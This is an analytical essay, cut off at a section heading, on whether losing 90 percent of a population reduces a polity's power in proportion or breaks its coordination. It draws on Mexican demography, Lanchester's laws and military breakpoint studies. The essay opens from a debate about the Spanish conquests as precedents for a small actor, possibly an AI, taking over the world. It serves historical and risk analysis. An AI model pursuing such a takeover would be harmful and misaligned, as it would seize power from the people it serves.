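# Do civilisations that lose 90 percent of their people lose power in proportion, or lose the ability to coordinate?

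## The disagreement and the terms needed to settle it

A society that loses 90 percent of its people might keep about a tenth of its power, or it might stop working as a society and keep almost none. Losses of that size are rare, but they did happen, above all among the peoples of the Americas and the Pacific after Europeans brought smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases new to those regions. Historians have long studied how these losses affected the states and peoples that suffered them, and more recently writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the question too. Small bands of Spaniards brought down empires of millions in Mexico and Peru, and some of these writers take that as a sign that an AI system with modest resources could take over a much larger world. But smallpox had reached both empires before they fell. If the disease had already wrecked them, the Spanish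 victories are weak evidence of what a small force can do to a healthy opponent.

### The exchange of March 2020

The dispute took its present form in the comments under Daniel Kokotajlo's blog post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), written for the research project AI Impacts. The post describes Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca empire, and the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean under Afonso de Albuquerque. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, had. Kokotajlo attributed the outcome to a moderate lead in technology and to skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests. He argued that a single actor can take over the world without first having more power than the rest of the world combined. He warned that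 he was not a historian and that a few case studies, though suggestive, prove nothing about AI.

Matthew Barnett, who was preparing a summary of the post for a newsletter on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), thought the post had the cause wrong. From his reading of the historical literature, he concluded that Old World diseases were the main cause of the conquests and that technology and strategy contributed rather little. Smallpox reached the Inca before the Spaniards did and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir. Two surviving sons then fought over the throne, and Pizarro arrived as that war ended. For Mexico, Barnett relied on an account in which Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan to find that the Aztec army's chain of command had collapsed and its surviving soldiers were weak from disease.

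He also argued that European powers could not conquer African states until the late nineteenth century, although many of those states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. The difference, he argued, was that Africans had immunity to the diseases that Europeans carried. Kokotajlo countered that if Africa's own diseases kept Europeans out, then Africa is not an example of European technology and experience failing against healthy opponents.

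His main answer, though, was what he came to call the 90 percent argument. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Disease did not hand the empires to the Spaniards directly. It helped them by causing disorder and by reducing the empires' political and economic strength.
2. The reduction in strength was at most about 90 percent.
3. If one ignores disease, the conquests suggest that a force with a small lead in technology and experience can take over a region 10,000 times its size.
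4. A region that has lost 90 percent of its strength counts, for this purpose, as a region a tenth as large. So the conquests still suggest that such a force can take over a region 1,000 times its size.
5. The disorder calls for a qualification, "in times of chaos and disruption", but civil wars and wars between neighbours bring about such times often enough without any epidemic.

Multiplying 10,000 by 0.1 gives 1,000, and a ratio of a thousand to one is still astonishing. The argument depends on step 2, which Kokotajlo did not defend separately. Step 2 presumably appeals to people because they assume that a population reduced by 90 percent has lost 90 percent of its soldiers, farmers and taxpayers, and can hardly have lost more than that. He did offer a thought experiment in which there was no disease, but the Aztecs and Incas were 90 percent fewer and in the middle of a civil war. He said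 that the Spaniards would still have won, and that their victory would still have proved his point.

The thought experiment assumes a clean 90 percent cut in output with everything else held constant, which Barnett thought was the wrong thing to picture. A society that has always been small has offices, armies and supply lines that fit its size, whereas one that has just shrunk to a tenth has the offices of a large society, most of them empty. Barnett replied that a civilisation in that condition has in effect ceased to exist, and that its chain of command would be in a shambles. He could well imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if nine Spaniards in ten had died. Kokotajlo could not, because he thought the Incas would still have lacked the technology and the experience.

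A few days later Barnett gave further reasons to expect disorder from disease in particular. He thought that internal threats, such as epidemics, tend to divide empires, while outside enemies tend to unite them. His example was the plague of Athens, which arguably cost the Athenians the Peloponnesian War. The example is weak, since the plague broke out in 430 BC and Athens fought on until 404. Mexico and Peru also faced an outside enemy, so by Barnett's principle the invasion should have united people while the disease divided them.

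He also pointed out that the Aztecs and Incas had no germ theory. They may have thought the epidemic was a punishment from the gods, and they probably spent much effort blaming one another for it. The survivors of a ruinous war, such as Paraguay's in the 1860s, knew who had killed their people. This is conjecture, as Barnett's wording made clear, but we can test it because no society before the nineteenth century had a germ theory either. If governments collapse because people don't know the cause of an epidemic, the Black Death should have brought down many in Europe.

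Barnett also argued that many survivors had lasting disabilities, and that during the outbreak healthy adults had to nurse the sick while crops went untended and famine followed. A count of the dead therefore understates the damage. This is probably the soundest of his additions, but it supports his position less than it seems to, because it is a reason to count able-bodied adults instead of all survivors. Someone who believes that power falls in proportion to population can use the lower number and still believe it. Kokotajlo granted that all of these points counted in Barnett's favour.

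Barnett and Kokotajlo disagreed about what lesson to draw from the history. Barnett thought that if the argument only works for a civilisation already in disarray, the lesson is to study what caused the disarray, which for AI might be an engineered pandemic rather than superior cunning. Kokotajlo accepted for a time that the argument was limited in this way, but changed his mind after reading several histories of the conquests.

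### A proposed test, and two doubts about it

A commenter named Alexis tried to state the disagreement in a form that evidence could settle. Alexis summarised Kokotajlo as holding that a civilisation that loses 90 percent of its people loses about 90 percent of its power, and Barnett as holding that it loses something like 99.9 percent or more, chiefly because the survivors can no longer coordinate. Alexis then asked whether a historical survey of such civilisations would resolve the matter. Kokotajlo called the summary accurate, and Barnett said it described his position fairly well. The 99.9 percent figure was Alexis's interpretation of Barnett's view, and Barnett had not proposed it himself.

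Even so, the figure matters. If a region 10,000 times the size of the invading force keeps only a thousandth of its power, it is equivalent to a region only ten times the force's size, and a better-armed force's victory at those odds is far less remarkable. Both positions can be placed on a single scale using the scaling exponent, which measures how steeply power falls as population falls. The true loss need not match either of the two points Alexis marked, and could be 97 percent of a people's power or only 60 percent.

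Kokotajlo tentatively agreed to the proposal, but he thought cases in which 90 percent of a population dies were probably very rare, and it was not clear to him how to measure power. Whether the society was later conquered is the obvious measure, but it is of little use here. As Kokotajlo noted, most civilisations are not ten times as powerful as all their neighbours, so even a strictly proportionate loss would leave most of them open to conquest. Since both men would predict defeat, the way to tell their positions apart is to look at how a society governed, taxed and fought between the loss and the defeat, if any time passed between them.

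Kokotajlo also had a narrower test. Cortés and Pizarro won largely because many people in Mexico and Peru joined or obeyed them, and for him the crux was whether those people would have done so without the disease. He would concede if the histories showed that epidemics had left people desperate and confused enough to accept offers they would otherwise have refused. He expected to find instead that the allies saw a powerful newcomer and a chance to bring down an old oppressor. He also doubted that a larger native population would have saved the empires, since roughly half of the additional warriors would have fought for the Spanish. This test separates the disagreement about power from the lesson about conquest, because an empire could keep its whole chain of command through an epidemic and still fall to a coalition of its own subjects.

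### What the words mean

Some of the disagreement in the thread comes from loose use of "civilisation", "power" and "coordinate". "Civilisation" is the least precise of the three. The Nahuatl language and the farming villages of central Mexico outlived the Aztec empire by centuries, so whether the civilisation "ceased to exist" depends on whether the word refers to the language, the villages or the empire. A better unit is the polity, which is any self-governing political body, from a league of villages to an empire.

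**Power** is what a polity can make happen against opposition. It appears in the territory the polity holds, the revenue it raises, the forces it fields and the autonomy it keeps. A town council has power over a street if it can close the street to cars even if the shopkeepers object.

**Coordination capacity** is the ability to replace leaders, get orders obeyed at a distance, collect resources and act jointly. A school has it if a deputy can keep the timetable running when the head teacher falls ill. Power also depends on people and goods, so a polity may keep all its coordination capacity and still become much weaker.

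A **chain of command** is narrower still. It is the line of authority through which orders pass from leaders to those who carry them out. In a restaurant kitchen, it runs from the head chef to the cooks at each station and then to their assistants. A gap in the line does lasting harm only if nobody can fill it. Barnett's evidence from Mexico concerned an army's chain of command at one moment in a war. To draw a conclusion from it about the coordination capacity of a whole civilisation, he would need to show that the Aztecs could not appoint new commanders.

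**Coordination collapse** is a loss of coordination capacity so large that power falls far more than population does. A taxi firm with thirty staff would suffer one if its three dispatchers all left in the same week. It would lose a tenth of its people but most of its trade, because the drivers would still have their cars but nobody would be sending them to customers. Barnett holds that a 90 percent loss of population causes a coordination collapse, and Kokotajlo holds that it generally does not. Disorder, a disputed succession or a lost battle would count as a coordination collapse only if power fell far more than population did.

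A **virgin-soil epidemic** is an outbreak among people with no earlier exposure to the disease. If chickenpox enters a household where nobody has had it, everyone may be in bed at once and nobody can cook. Where a disease is familiar, most adults have survived it and can nurse the young, but in a virgin-soil epidemic rulers, soldiers and farmers fall ill together with their children. This is the feature most relevant to coordination. The historian Alfred Crosby coined the term, and others have since objected that it makes the deaths look purely biological, when slaving, forced labour and displacement left people much more vulnerable. The definition used here refers only to earlier exposure and leaves open why so many people died.

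### A loss that had mostly not yet happened

The 90 percent figure came into doubt during the exchange. Barnett gave 40 percent as the share of Aztecs who died of disease. Kokotajlo, writing from memory, thought that the loss at the time of the conquests was nearer 50 percent than 90, and that later epidemics had added the rest. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, but the figures of around 90 percent for Mexico describe a decline that continued for decades under Spanish rule. Both men were therefore arguing partly about losses that came after the empires fell.

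The correction matters more for Barnett's case than for Kokotajlo's. If power falls in proportion to population, a loss of half reduces Kokotajlo's 10,000 to 5,000, a minor discount. Barnett's case now needs a stronger claim. If the Aztec chain of command was beyond repair after a loss of 40 percent, coordination fails at a much smaller loss than his claim about 90 percent required, and we should expect similar failures wherever an epidemic killed on that scale.

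In most of Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards were already governing by the time the population had fallen by nine-tenths. The two conquests that began the argument therefore cannot show directly what such a loss does to a polity that still rules itself. A survey of that question has to include peoples who kept their own government while their numbers fell.

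## What each answer predicts, in numbers

The scaling exponent, written *a*, turns the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Barnett into numbers:

power left = (population left)^*a*

Both quantities are shares of the starting amount, so a people with 10 percent of its population left has a population share of 0.1. Power falls in proportion to population if *a* is 1, and faster if *a* is larger.

| Exponent *a* | Power left when 10 percent of the people remain | What a 10,000-to-1 advantage becomes | Power left when half of the people remain |
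|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 1,000 to 1 | 50 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | 100 to 1 | 25 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 10 to 1 | 12.5 percent |

Kokotajlo's position is *a* = 1, and the position Alexis attributed to Barnett is *a* = 3 or more. The exponent for a real case is the logarithm of the share of power left divided by the logarithm of the share of population left. A people that kept 3 percent of its power after losing 90 percent of its population would have an exponent of about 1.5. A people that kept 40 percent would have an exponent of 0.4. Values below 1 are possible because the survivors may still hold the best land, the forts and the food stores, and the mountains around them are as hard to cross as before.

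The last column of the table matters because the empires had probably lost half their people or fewer when the Spaniards defeated them. With half the people gone, even *a* = 3 leaves an eighth of the power, and the empires' advantage is still 1,250 to 1. The exponent would have to be about 10 to reduce that advantage to 10 to 1, or about 13.5 with the 40 percent mortality that Barnett gave for the Aztecs.

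Under the formula, power declines smoothly, with every halving of the population cutting it by the same fraction. A real polity might instead lose power in simple proportion until two-thirds of its people were gone and then fail all at once. An exponent fitted to smaller losses would then badly understate the damage at 90 percent. An exponent that fits one case also may not hold for the next.

### Lanchester's laws of combat

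The English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote down equations for battles during the First World War, and they give a reason to expect an exponent of 1 or 2. His best-known case is a battle in which everyone can aim at any enemy. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets it out for a red force of R units and a green force of G units, where each red unit destroys *r* enemies per unit of time and each green unit destroys *g*:

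dR/dt = −*g*G and dG/dt = −*r*R

Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing one side's loss equation by the other's and integrating shows that *r*R² − *g*G² stays constant, where R and G are the numbers of red and green units and *r* and *g* are the effectiveness of each unit. A side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red's strength is 4 to green's 3, so red wins, and half of its units survive.

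Under this square law, an army that shrinks to a tenth keeps a hundredth of its strength, so *a* = 2. Each survivor would have to fight a hundred times as well to make up for the loss.

Lanchester's linear law applies when extra fighters cannot all join in. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes it as a series of one-on-one duels, and also as a good model for artillery that fires into an area without picking targets. Under this law, *g*G − *r*R stays constant, so a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its number of fighters, and *a* = 1. According to *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021), a few more soldiers can easily make up for poor skill under the square law but not under the linear law.

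Which law fits depends on the weapons. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) matches the linear law to ancient combat with hand weapons and the square law to direct fire. Armies that fought mostly with clubs, spears and swords should be closer to the linear law, although archers and slingers could concentrate their aim. The fit may also depend on the army's size. In *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019), a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers while it is small and in simple proportion to them once it is large. If that is right, a very large army loses strength in proportion to its numbers at first and faster than that once it has become small, so its exponent over the whole 90 percent loss is between 1 and 2.

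Ambushes complicate the choice. The 2019 paper with the duels also describes a mixed model, due to Deitchman, in which a hidden side aims at an exposed side, which fires back into the area where it thinks its enemy is. The equations imply that the hidden side's strength is proportional to its numbers, and the exposed side's to the square of its numbers. A people that has lost nine-tenths of its fighters and takes to ambush would be at *a* = 1, however badly its old field army would have suffered.

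Both laws assume two isolated forces with no reinforcements and constant effectiveness. A polity also has walls, allies, harvests and the option of not fighting, so the laws are only a rough guide to its power. They do help show how large a loss Barnett's argument must attribute to failed coordination. Neither law gives an exponent of 3, which would leave a polity with 0.1 percent of its former power after it lost 90 percent of its people. To fall that far, it would have to fail to use 90 percent of the strength the square law predicts (1 percent of the original), or 99 percent of the strength the linear law predicts (10 percent of the original).

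### A chain of command after the deaths

The most obvious way survivors might come to waste that much is through a broken chain of command. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers, for a state more neatly organised than any real one.

Suppose a ruler has ten governors, each governor has ten captains, each captain has ten sergeants, and each sergeant has ten soldiers. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 people, and every soldier has four superiors. An epidemic kills nine people in ten at random. The chance that a surviving soldier's four superiors are all alive is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001. About a thousand soldiers survive, and probably none of them has all four superiors still alive.

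On that day, Barnett's description of a chain of command in a shambles would be accurate. It would be nearly as accurate if 40 percent died, because only about 13 percent of the surviving soldiers would still have all four superiors. We should therefore expect reports that an army's chain of command broke during an epidemic in either case.

About 1,111 people survive, the number needed for the same structure with one layer fewer. On average, they include 100 sergeants, 10 captains and one governor. Each sergeant can command ten soldiers, each captain ten sergeants, and the governor can command the ten captains and rule. Nobody has to command more people than before. There is about a one in three chance that all ten governors die, in which case someone of lower rank would have to take over.

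The survivors have lost their connections to one another. A sergeant from the north must accept a captain from the south whom he has never met, and both must accept the governor as ruler. The survivors are also spread over a territory that once held ten times as many people, so messages must travel as far as before, with fewer people to carry them. A polity at war may not have time to regroup.

The share of posts left empty depends on how fast people refill them compared with how fast the holders die, so the speed of a population loss matters a great deal. A 90 percent decline over forty years is a fall of about 5.6 percent a year. If it takes a month to fill a vacancy, about one post in two hundred is empty at any moment, and a soldier has all four superiors in place about 98 percent of the time. If the same decline happens within a month, nearly every post is empty at once. Someone who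 expects coordination to collapse should therefore expect it mainly after sudden losses, and a slow decline to a tenth of the population is a poor test of the idea.

### Random deaths and targeted ones

Real societies are not pure hierarchies, and the deaths are not always random. The physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two kinds of computer-generated network in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, nearly all nodes had a similar number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most had very few and a handful had a great many. They removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the distances between the remaining nodes and the size of the largest connected cluster.

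When Albert and colleagues removed nodes from the evenly linked network, it fell into small pieces once about 28 percent were gone, whether they chose nodes at random or took the best-connected first. Under random removal, the scale-free network's main cluster shrank gradually as single nodes dropped off, with only a faint sign of a threshold at around 75 percent. When they removed the best-connected nodes first, the scale-free network broke up at about 18 percent. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after they removed only the 3 percent with the most links.

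An epidemic is closer to random removal, although it may reach courts and cities first. Conquest is targeted removal when the conqueror seizes the ruler and kills the nobles. The results therefore suggest that conquest could harm coordination far more per death than disease. They support Kokotajlo less than this might imply, because a loss of 90 percent is beyond all of these thresholds, including the faint one at 75 percent. However, the nodes in the experiment never formed new links, whereas people who lose a neighbour or a lord can find another. The experiment therefore models the first weeks after a disaster fairly well but the following years poorly.

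Links outside the official hierarchy should help in those first weeks. In *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*, Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003) started with a pure hierarchy like the one above and added informal links between its members. The likelihood of a link depended on the two members' ranks and how far apart they were in the organisation. They then simulated message-passing to see who became overloaded, and removed members to see whether the rest stayed connected. A pure hierarchy did badly because losing someone near the top cuts off everyone below. The best designs had informal links at every level, densest near the top, and a small number of these links gave most of the benefit. The model concerned modern firms and communication networks. If it applies to older polities at all, the informal links would be marriages between noble families, shared temples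 and trading partnerships, and a state whose provinces dealt only with the capital would be unusually fragile.

### Casualties and the breakdown of military units

Armies want to know how many casualties a unit can take before it stops working, and a common rule of thumb was about 30 percent. Dorothy Clark of the Operations Research Office, a US military research body, tested the rule in 1954 against the records of 44 American infantry battalions in seven engagements of the Second World War in Europe. *Forced Changes of Combat Posture* (Fain, Anderson and colleagues, 1988) reproduces her main figures. Battalions had lost between 6 and 99 percent of their men when they gave up an attack and went over to defence, and between 11 and 73 percent when they gave up a defence and withdrew. Clark called the idea of a fixed breaking point "a gross oversimplification". Of the 43 breakdowns she examined,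 15 came after the battalion had lost more than 40 percent of its men, according to the Dupuy Institute's *C-WAM 4 (Breakpoints)* (2018).

Two details in her data are relevant to coordination. Communications failed in every breakdown she studied, usually before the unit broke down, but this was apparently never the decisive cause. Enlisted losses at withdrawal were also higher in longer engagements, averaging 26 percent in those of 6 to 11 days and 52 percent in those of 13 to 22 days. Units may tolerate slow losses better, but longer battles also give them more time to lose men, and the averages come from nine and four cases respectively.

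Later researchers did not find a threshold either. In *Decision in Battle*, Helmbold (1971) tested a looser version, in which a force becomes more likely to give up as it loses a larger share of its men, and found that this also conflicted with the records of past battles. In McQuie's study of finished battles, which Fain and colleagues also summarised, median losses were below 4 percent when an attacker gave up and below 8 percent when a defender did. Most of these forces stopped long before they ran out of men, because the enemy had outmanoeuvred them or for some other reason.

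Wainstein (1986), in *The Relationship of Battle Damage to Unit Combat Performance*, collected 54 actions from the First World War to the Falklands. In 43 of them the unit kept attacking or defending despite heavy to appalling losses. He chose the actions himself, so 43 out of 54 is not a survival rate. In March 1915 a battalion of the Scottish Rifles attacked at Neuve Chapelle with 700 men. Within ninety minutes, thirty of the fifty sergeants and corporals and all but two of the officers were dead or badly wounded. Privates took over as leaders and the attack went on, although the battalion lost 469 men that day. Three years later the same battalion, rebuilt several times by then, lost 638 of about 700 men (91 percent) in ten days, and the survivors regrouped and kept fighting.

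The Scottish Rifles are good evidence that people can refill posts very quickly under terrible conditions. They are weaker evidence about societies, because the battalion belonged to an army that still fed it, supplied it and gave it orders, and a stricken empire has nobody outside it to do the same. Wainstein also counted a unit as effective if any of its men fought on as an organised body. That is a lenient test, and it does not show whether a tenth of the men had a tenth of the old strength. The Dupuy Institute's *The 40% Rule* (2024) notes that no known study has measured how far a unit's effectiveness falls with its casualties, so there is no exponent for battalions to apply to empires. Robert Best's 1966 report for the Research Analysis Corporation, which Wainstein summarised, concluded that the effect of casualties on the outcome could be "disproportionate and decisive, proportionate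 and substantial, or none at all". That allows almost any exponent from zero upwards.

### When rivals suffer the same loss

So far only one side has lost people. An epidemic usually strikes a polity's neighbours too, which makes it a common shock. If two rivals have the same exponent *a* and lose the same share of their people, their power shrinks by the same factor and the ratio between them does not change. An empire twice as powerful as its neighbour is still twice as powerful afterwards, whether *a* is 1 or 3.

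The cancellation fails when an outsider escapes the disease. Suppose, as an illustration, that an empire has 100 units of power, its local enemies have 60, and a band of immune invaders has 1. Before the epidemic, the invaders and the local enemies together have 61 and should lose. If both local sides then lose 90 percent of their people and *a* = 1, the alliance has 7 units against the empire's 10 and should still lose. If *a* = 2, the empire has 1 unit, its local enemies have 0.6, and the invaders still have 1, so the alliance wins by 1.6 to 1. The ratio of power between the empire and its local enemies is the same in every case, but with a higher exponent, a small immune force can tip the balance after fewer deaths.

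It also fails when the rivals have different exponents. An empire that depends on a long chain of command may have an exponent of 3, while a neighbouring league of self-sufficient villages has an exponent of 1. An epidemic that killed 90 percent of both populations would then multiply the league's relative power by a hundred. Cases where loosely organised peoples overran centralised ones after an epidemic struck both would be good evidence for Barnett. A civilisation's survival among equally stricken neighbours is much weaker evidence for Kokotajlo, because the neighbours may have been weakened just as much.

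### Four tests of coordination

Because the shock also hit a polity's rivals, one has to compare the polity with its own past as well as with them. Historical records rarely give a figure for power, but they often show how well each of the four parts of coordination capacity survived.

1. **Succession.** When a ruler or commander dies, does someone take the office, and do others accept them? A collapse would appear as long vacancies or as claimants whom nobody obeys. A civil war between two claimants is more ambiguous than it looks, because each of them needs a working chain of command to keep an army in the field.

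2. **Obedience at a distance.** Do officials and communities several days' travel from the capital still act on its orders? If a province stops obeying, it matters how. A province that leaves under its own lord, with its own taxes and soldiers, has changed its allegiance and can still coordinate. In a province that has suffered a collapse, nobody is able to give orders at all.

3. **Collection of resources.** Does the polity still gather tribute, labour or food, and how much per survivor? If the population falls to a tenth and revenue falls to a tenth, collection works as well as it ever did. If revenue falls to a hundredth, the exponent for revenue is 2. Where tax or tribute records exist, this is the test that comes nearest to a measurement.

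4. **Joint action.** Can separate communities still fight, build or negotiate together? A people of 100,000 that used to field 10,000 warriors should field about 1,000 after a 90 percent loss if its coordination is intact. If it can assemble only 100, most of the survivors' strength is going to waste.

The date of each observation matters as much as the result, because almost any polity would fail all four tests during an epidemic that has half the population in bed. The two positions make different predictions about the next few years. If people refill the posts, the polity should pass the tests again at its smaller size. For Barnett's view to be right, the failure must last, and it must have begun before a conqueror removed the government.

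## How to measure a 90 percent loss, and how the figure misleads

Tests of succession, obedience, revenue and joint action measure what a polity could still do. Calculating a scaling exponent also requires knowing what share of its people remained, but in most of the famous cases nobody had counted the population before the loss.

An estimate of population loss depends on four choices: which group to follow, how many people it had at the start, when to stop counting, and which causes to include. Each choice can turn a 60 percent loss into a 90 percent loss, or the reverse, and the error carries over into the exponent, *a*. If an empire kept 5 percent of its power after losing 90 percent of its people, *a* is 1.3, close to Kokotajlo's position. If it lost only half its people, *a* is 4.3, which is steeper than the position Alexis attributed to Barnett. Overstating a population loss therefore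 makes polities look more resilient than they were.

### The starting number in central Mexico

The archaeologist Rebecca Storey notes, in an extract the B. H. Roberts Foundation published as *Rebecca Storey discusses the population of Mesoamerica*, that nobody has found a population figure in any pre-Columbian text, and probably nobody will. The earliest total that most specialists accept is for 1568, almost fifty years after Cortés landed in 1519, so every figure for 1519 is worked out backwards from later evidence. By 1568, Spanish officials had recounted most towns under a fairly uniform definition of a taxpayer. From those counts, the physiologist Sherburne Cook and the historian Woodrow Borah estimated that central Mexico had 2.65 million Indigenous people.

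Cook and Borah (1979), in *Essays in Population History*, put the population in 1518 at 25.2 million. They based such figures on tribute, the goods and labour that towns owed first to Aztec and then to Spanish rulers. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró (2023) describe the method in *Epidemias, población y tributo en Nueva España en el siglo XVI*. Before the 1560s the tribute lists seldom gave the number of taxpayers, so Cook and Borah priced the maize, cloth and other goods on each list and used other records to estimate what each taxpayer paid. They divided the total value of the goods by the payment per taxpayer to get the number of taxpayers, and from that they estimated the whole population. For 1519 they had even fewer sources and had to extrapolate further.

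The weak point in Cook and Borah's estimate is the payment per taxpayer. For the late 1540s, their calculations give 2 reales a head in the town of Tula and 63 in Cuautepec. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró doubt that tribute had ever followed population closely. The Aztecs had set a province's tribute partly by how hard it had resisted conquest, what it produced and how easily porters could carry the goods to the capital. Prices are also a problem, since Cook and Borah had only three maize prices for 1530 to 1534. In 1980 Rudolph Zambardino combined the uncertainties in all the assumptions and found that the 1519 population could be anywhere from 2.2 to 28 million. At the low end, central Mexico would have had fewer people before the conquest than in 1568.

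At the other extreme, the Argentine linguist Ángel Rosenblat estimated Mexico's population at 4.5 million in 1519, with a decline of only 22 percent by 1595. According to the historian Robert McCaa's *¿Fue el siglo XVI una catástrofe demográfica para México?* (1999), Rosenblat cited no Mexican source earlier than the figures that a royal chronicler had compiled by about 1570. For 1519 he relied on what seemed plausible. He thought that a much larger starting population would imply massacres on a scale impossible with sixteenth-century means, and he did not consider epidemics. This is a worse fault than Cook and Borah's, because they used a procedure that others could check.

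The table gives population figures, in millions, that McCaa collected. Cook and Simpson's 1948 estimate was an earlier attempt from Cook's side of the debate. The last column keeps each author's starting number but uses 2.65 million for 1568, on the assumption that this figure is right.

| Estimate | 1519 | 1595 | Loss by 1595 | Loss by 1568, if 2.65 million remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblat | 4.5 | 3.5 | 22 percent | 41 percent |
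| Zambardino | 5–10 | 1.1–1.7 | 66–89 percent | 47–74 percent |
| Cook and Simpson | 10.5 | 2.1–3.0 | 71–80 percent | 75 percent |
| Cook and Borah | 18–30 | 1.4 | 92–95 percent | 85–91 percent |

With the same number of survivors in 1568, the loss ranges from 41 to 91 percent, depending only on the starting population. McCaa prints minimum losses of 64 percent for Zambardino and 78 percent for Cook and Borah, but these are lower than his own population figures imply.

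The art historian George Kubler avoided estimating the starting population by measuring only change. He compared similar lists, from about 1546, 1570 and 1596, of 156 *encomiendas*, grants that gave a Spaniard the right to a town's tribute. He used chronicles and building records to fill in the earlier years, and estimated that the population fell by around 60 percent between 1520 and 1595. He warned that his method could not give total populations. Thomas Whitmore later simulated epidemics and harvests in the Valley of Mexico and found that losses there could have been between 69 and 96 percent.

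Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró conclude that a demographic catastrophe certainly happened and that epidemics were central to it, but that nobody can derive usable population totals from tribute lists older than the 1560s. They propose starting from the 1568 count and working backwards through each epidemic and recovery. Until someone does this convincingly, "90 percent" for central Mexico is one respectable estimate towards the upper end of a wide range.

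### Ninety percent of a hemisphere

The best-known figure for the Americas as a whole comes from Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, a study of whether forest regrowing on abandoned fields had lowered carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They took 119 published population estimates for seven regions and added them up in every possible combination. Their central estimate for 1492 is 60.5 million people, and half of the totals fall between 44.8 and 78.2 million. About 6 million people remained a century later, a loss of 90 percent, with the middle half of the estimates falling between 87 and 92 percent.

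Koch and colleagues say they included all earlier studies without judging their quality, so their pool contains the tribute-based figure for Mexico that Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró reject. The estimates are also not independent of one another. The anthropologist Henry Dobyns, for example, applied the rate of decline in the better-documented parts of Mexico to Central America. If several authors share a mistaken assumption, pooling their results repeats the mistake without widening the range, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than 87 to 92 percent suggests. The three earlier land-use datasets that Koch and colleagues compare with their own imply losses of 65, 76 and 90 percent between 1500 and 1600.

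Even an exact average for the hemisphere would be a poor guide to any one polity, because by 1600 some peoples had lost nearly everyone while others had hardly begun to decline.

### The group and the end date

In Cook and Borah's series for central Mexico, the size of the loss depends heavily on the end date. From their starting estimate of 25.2 million people, the loss was 33 percent by 1532, 75 percent by 1548, 89 percent by 1568 and 96 percent by 1605. Even with one of the highest starting estimates, the loss did not reach 90 percent until the Aztec government had been gone for nearly half a century. A demographer can reasonably measure to the lowest point, but to measure what a loss does to a polity, one has to stop the count while the polity still governs itself.

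The lowest point also depends on which group is counted. In the Mixteca Alta, a highland region in the south, Cook and Borah place it between 1600 and 1620, with perhaps 3 or 4 percent of the pre-conquest population left. In west-central Mexico they place it around 1650, at about 12 percent of the 1548 level. Figures for single towns can be just as extreme. McCaa quotes the local historian Juan Bautista Pomar, who wrote in the 1580s that Texcoco had fallen from some 15,000 citizens to fewer than 600, a loss of about 96 percent.

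But not all of Texcoco's missing citizens had died. Kubler noted that people moved to mines, estates and cities to find work or escape tribute, so the town's losses included people who were alive in places like Mexico City. Departures may account for a larger share of the loss in smaller units. People could also drop out of the Indian count without moving, because officials became less consistent about whom they counted as Indian as mixed marriages became more common in colonial Mexico.

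### Which causes to count

Koch and colleagues write in their summary that European epidemics removed 90 percent of the population, but the body of the paper also lists war, enslavement and hunger as causes. The 90 percent is the total population loss, so disease alone must have killed a smaller share, though nobody can say precisely how much smaller.

The causes of death are hard to separate even in an eyewitness account. The friar Bernardino de Sahagún wrote from Mexico City in November 1576, three months into an epidemic, that in many houses everyone was ill at once and nobody could fetch a jug of water. He added that many people were dying of hunger and lack of care. One could attribute those deaths to the disease, to the famine or to the failure of neighbours and officials to organise help. The distinction matters for a test of coordination, because deaths from failed organisation are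 partly a result of the collapse one is trying to explain. Counting them as part of the initial shock makes the shock look larger and the collapse smaller.

The total should also include missing births. If young adults die or couples separate, the population keeps falling after the outbreak ends. A polity has more time to adjust to missing births than to the sudden death of its officials.

### The same 90 percent at different speeds

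A population that shrinks by about 2.3 percent a year for a century loses about 90 percent of its people, because 0.977^100 is about 0.1. Three epidemics that each kill 54 percent of those still alive have the same result, since 0.46^3 is also about 0.1.

As with the army's chain of command, the damage depends on how many posts fall vacant at once. A council of 40 that shrinks in proportion to the population would lose roughly one member in the first year of the slow decline, about 22 in the first of the three epidemics, and 36 if 90 percent of the population died within a year. Only the last case resembles the society that Barnett described in 2020.

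Central Mexico was closest to the second pattern. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró accept Sahagún's list of three great epidemics, in 1520–21, 1544–48 and 1576–80, and think the population partly recovered after the first two. If it grew by a quarter in each interval, three equally deadly epidemics would each have to kill 60 percent of the population to produce a 90 percent loss, compared with 54 percent if there was no growth. The equal death rates are only for illustration, and McCaa thinks the first epidemic probably killed a smaller proportion than the later two.

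A series of epidemics can also test the exponent before the full loss has happened. If *a* = 3, the first of the three outbreaks would already leave a polity with about a tenth of its power, so the failure should be severe and visible, unless power fails suddenly at some later threshold.

### The Jemez villages, a better-measured case

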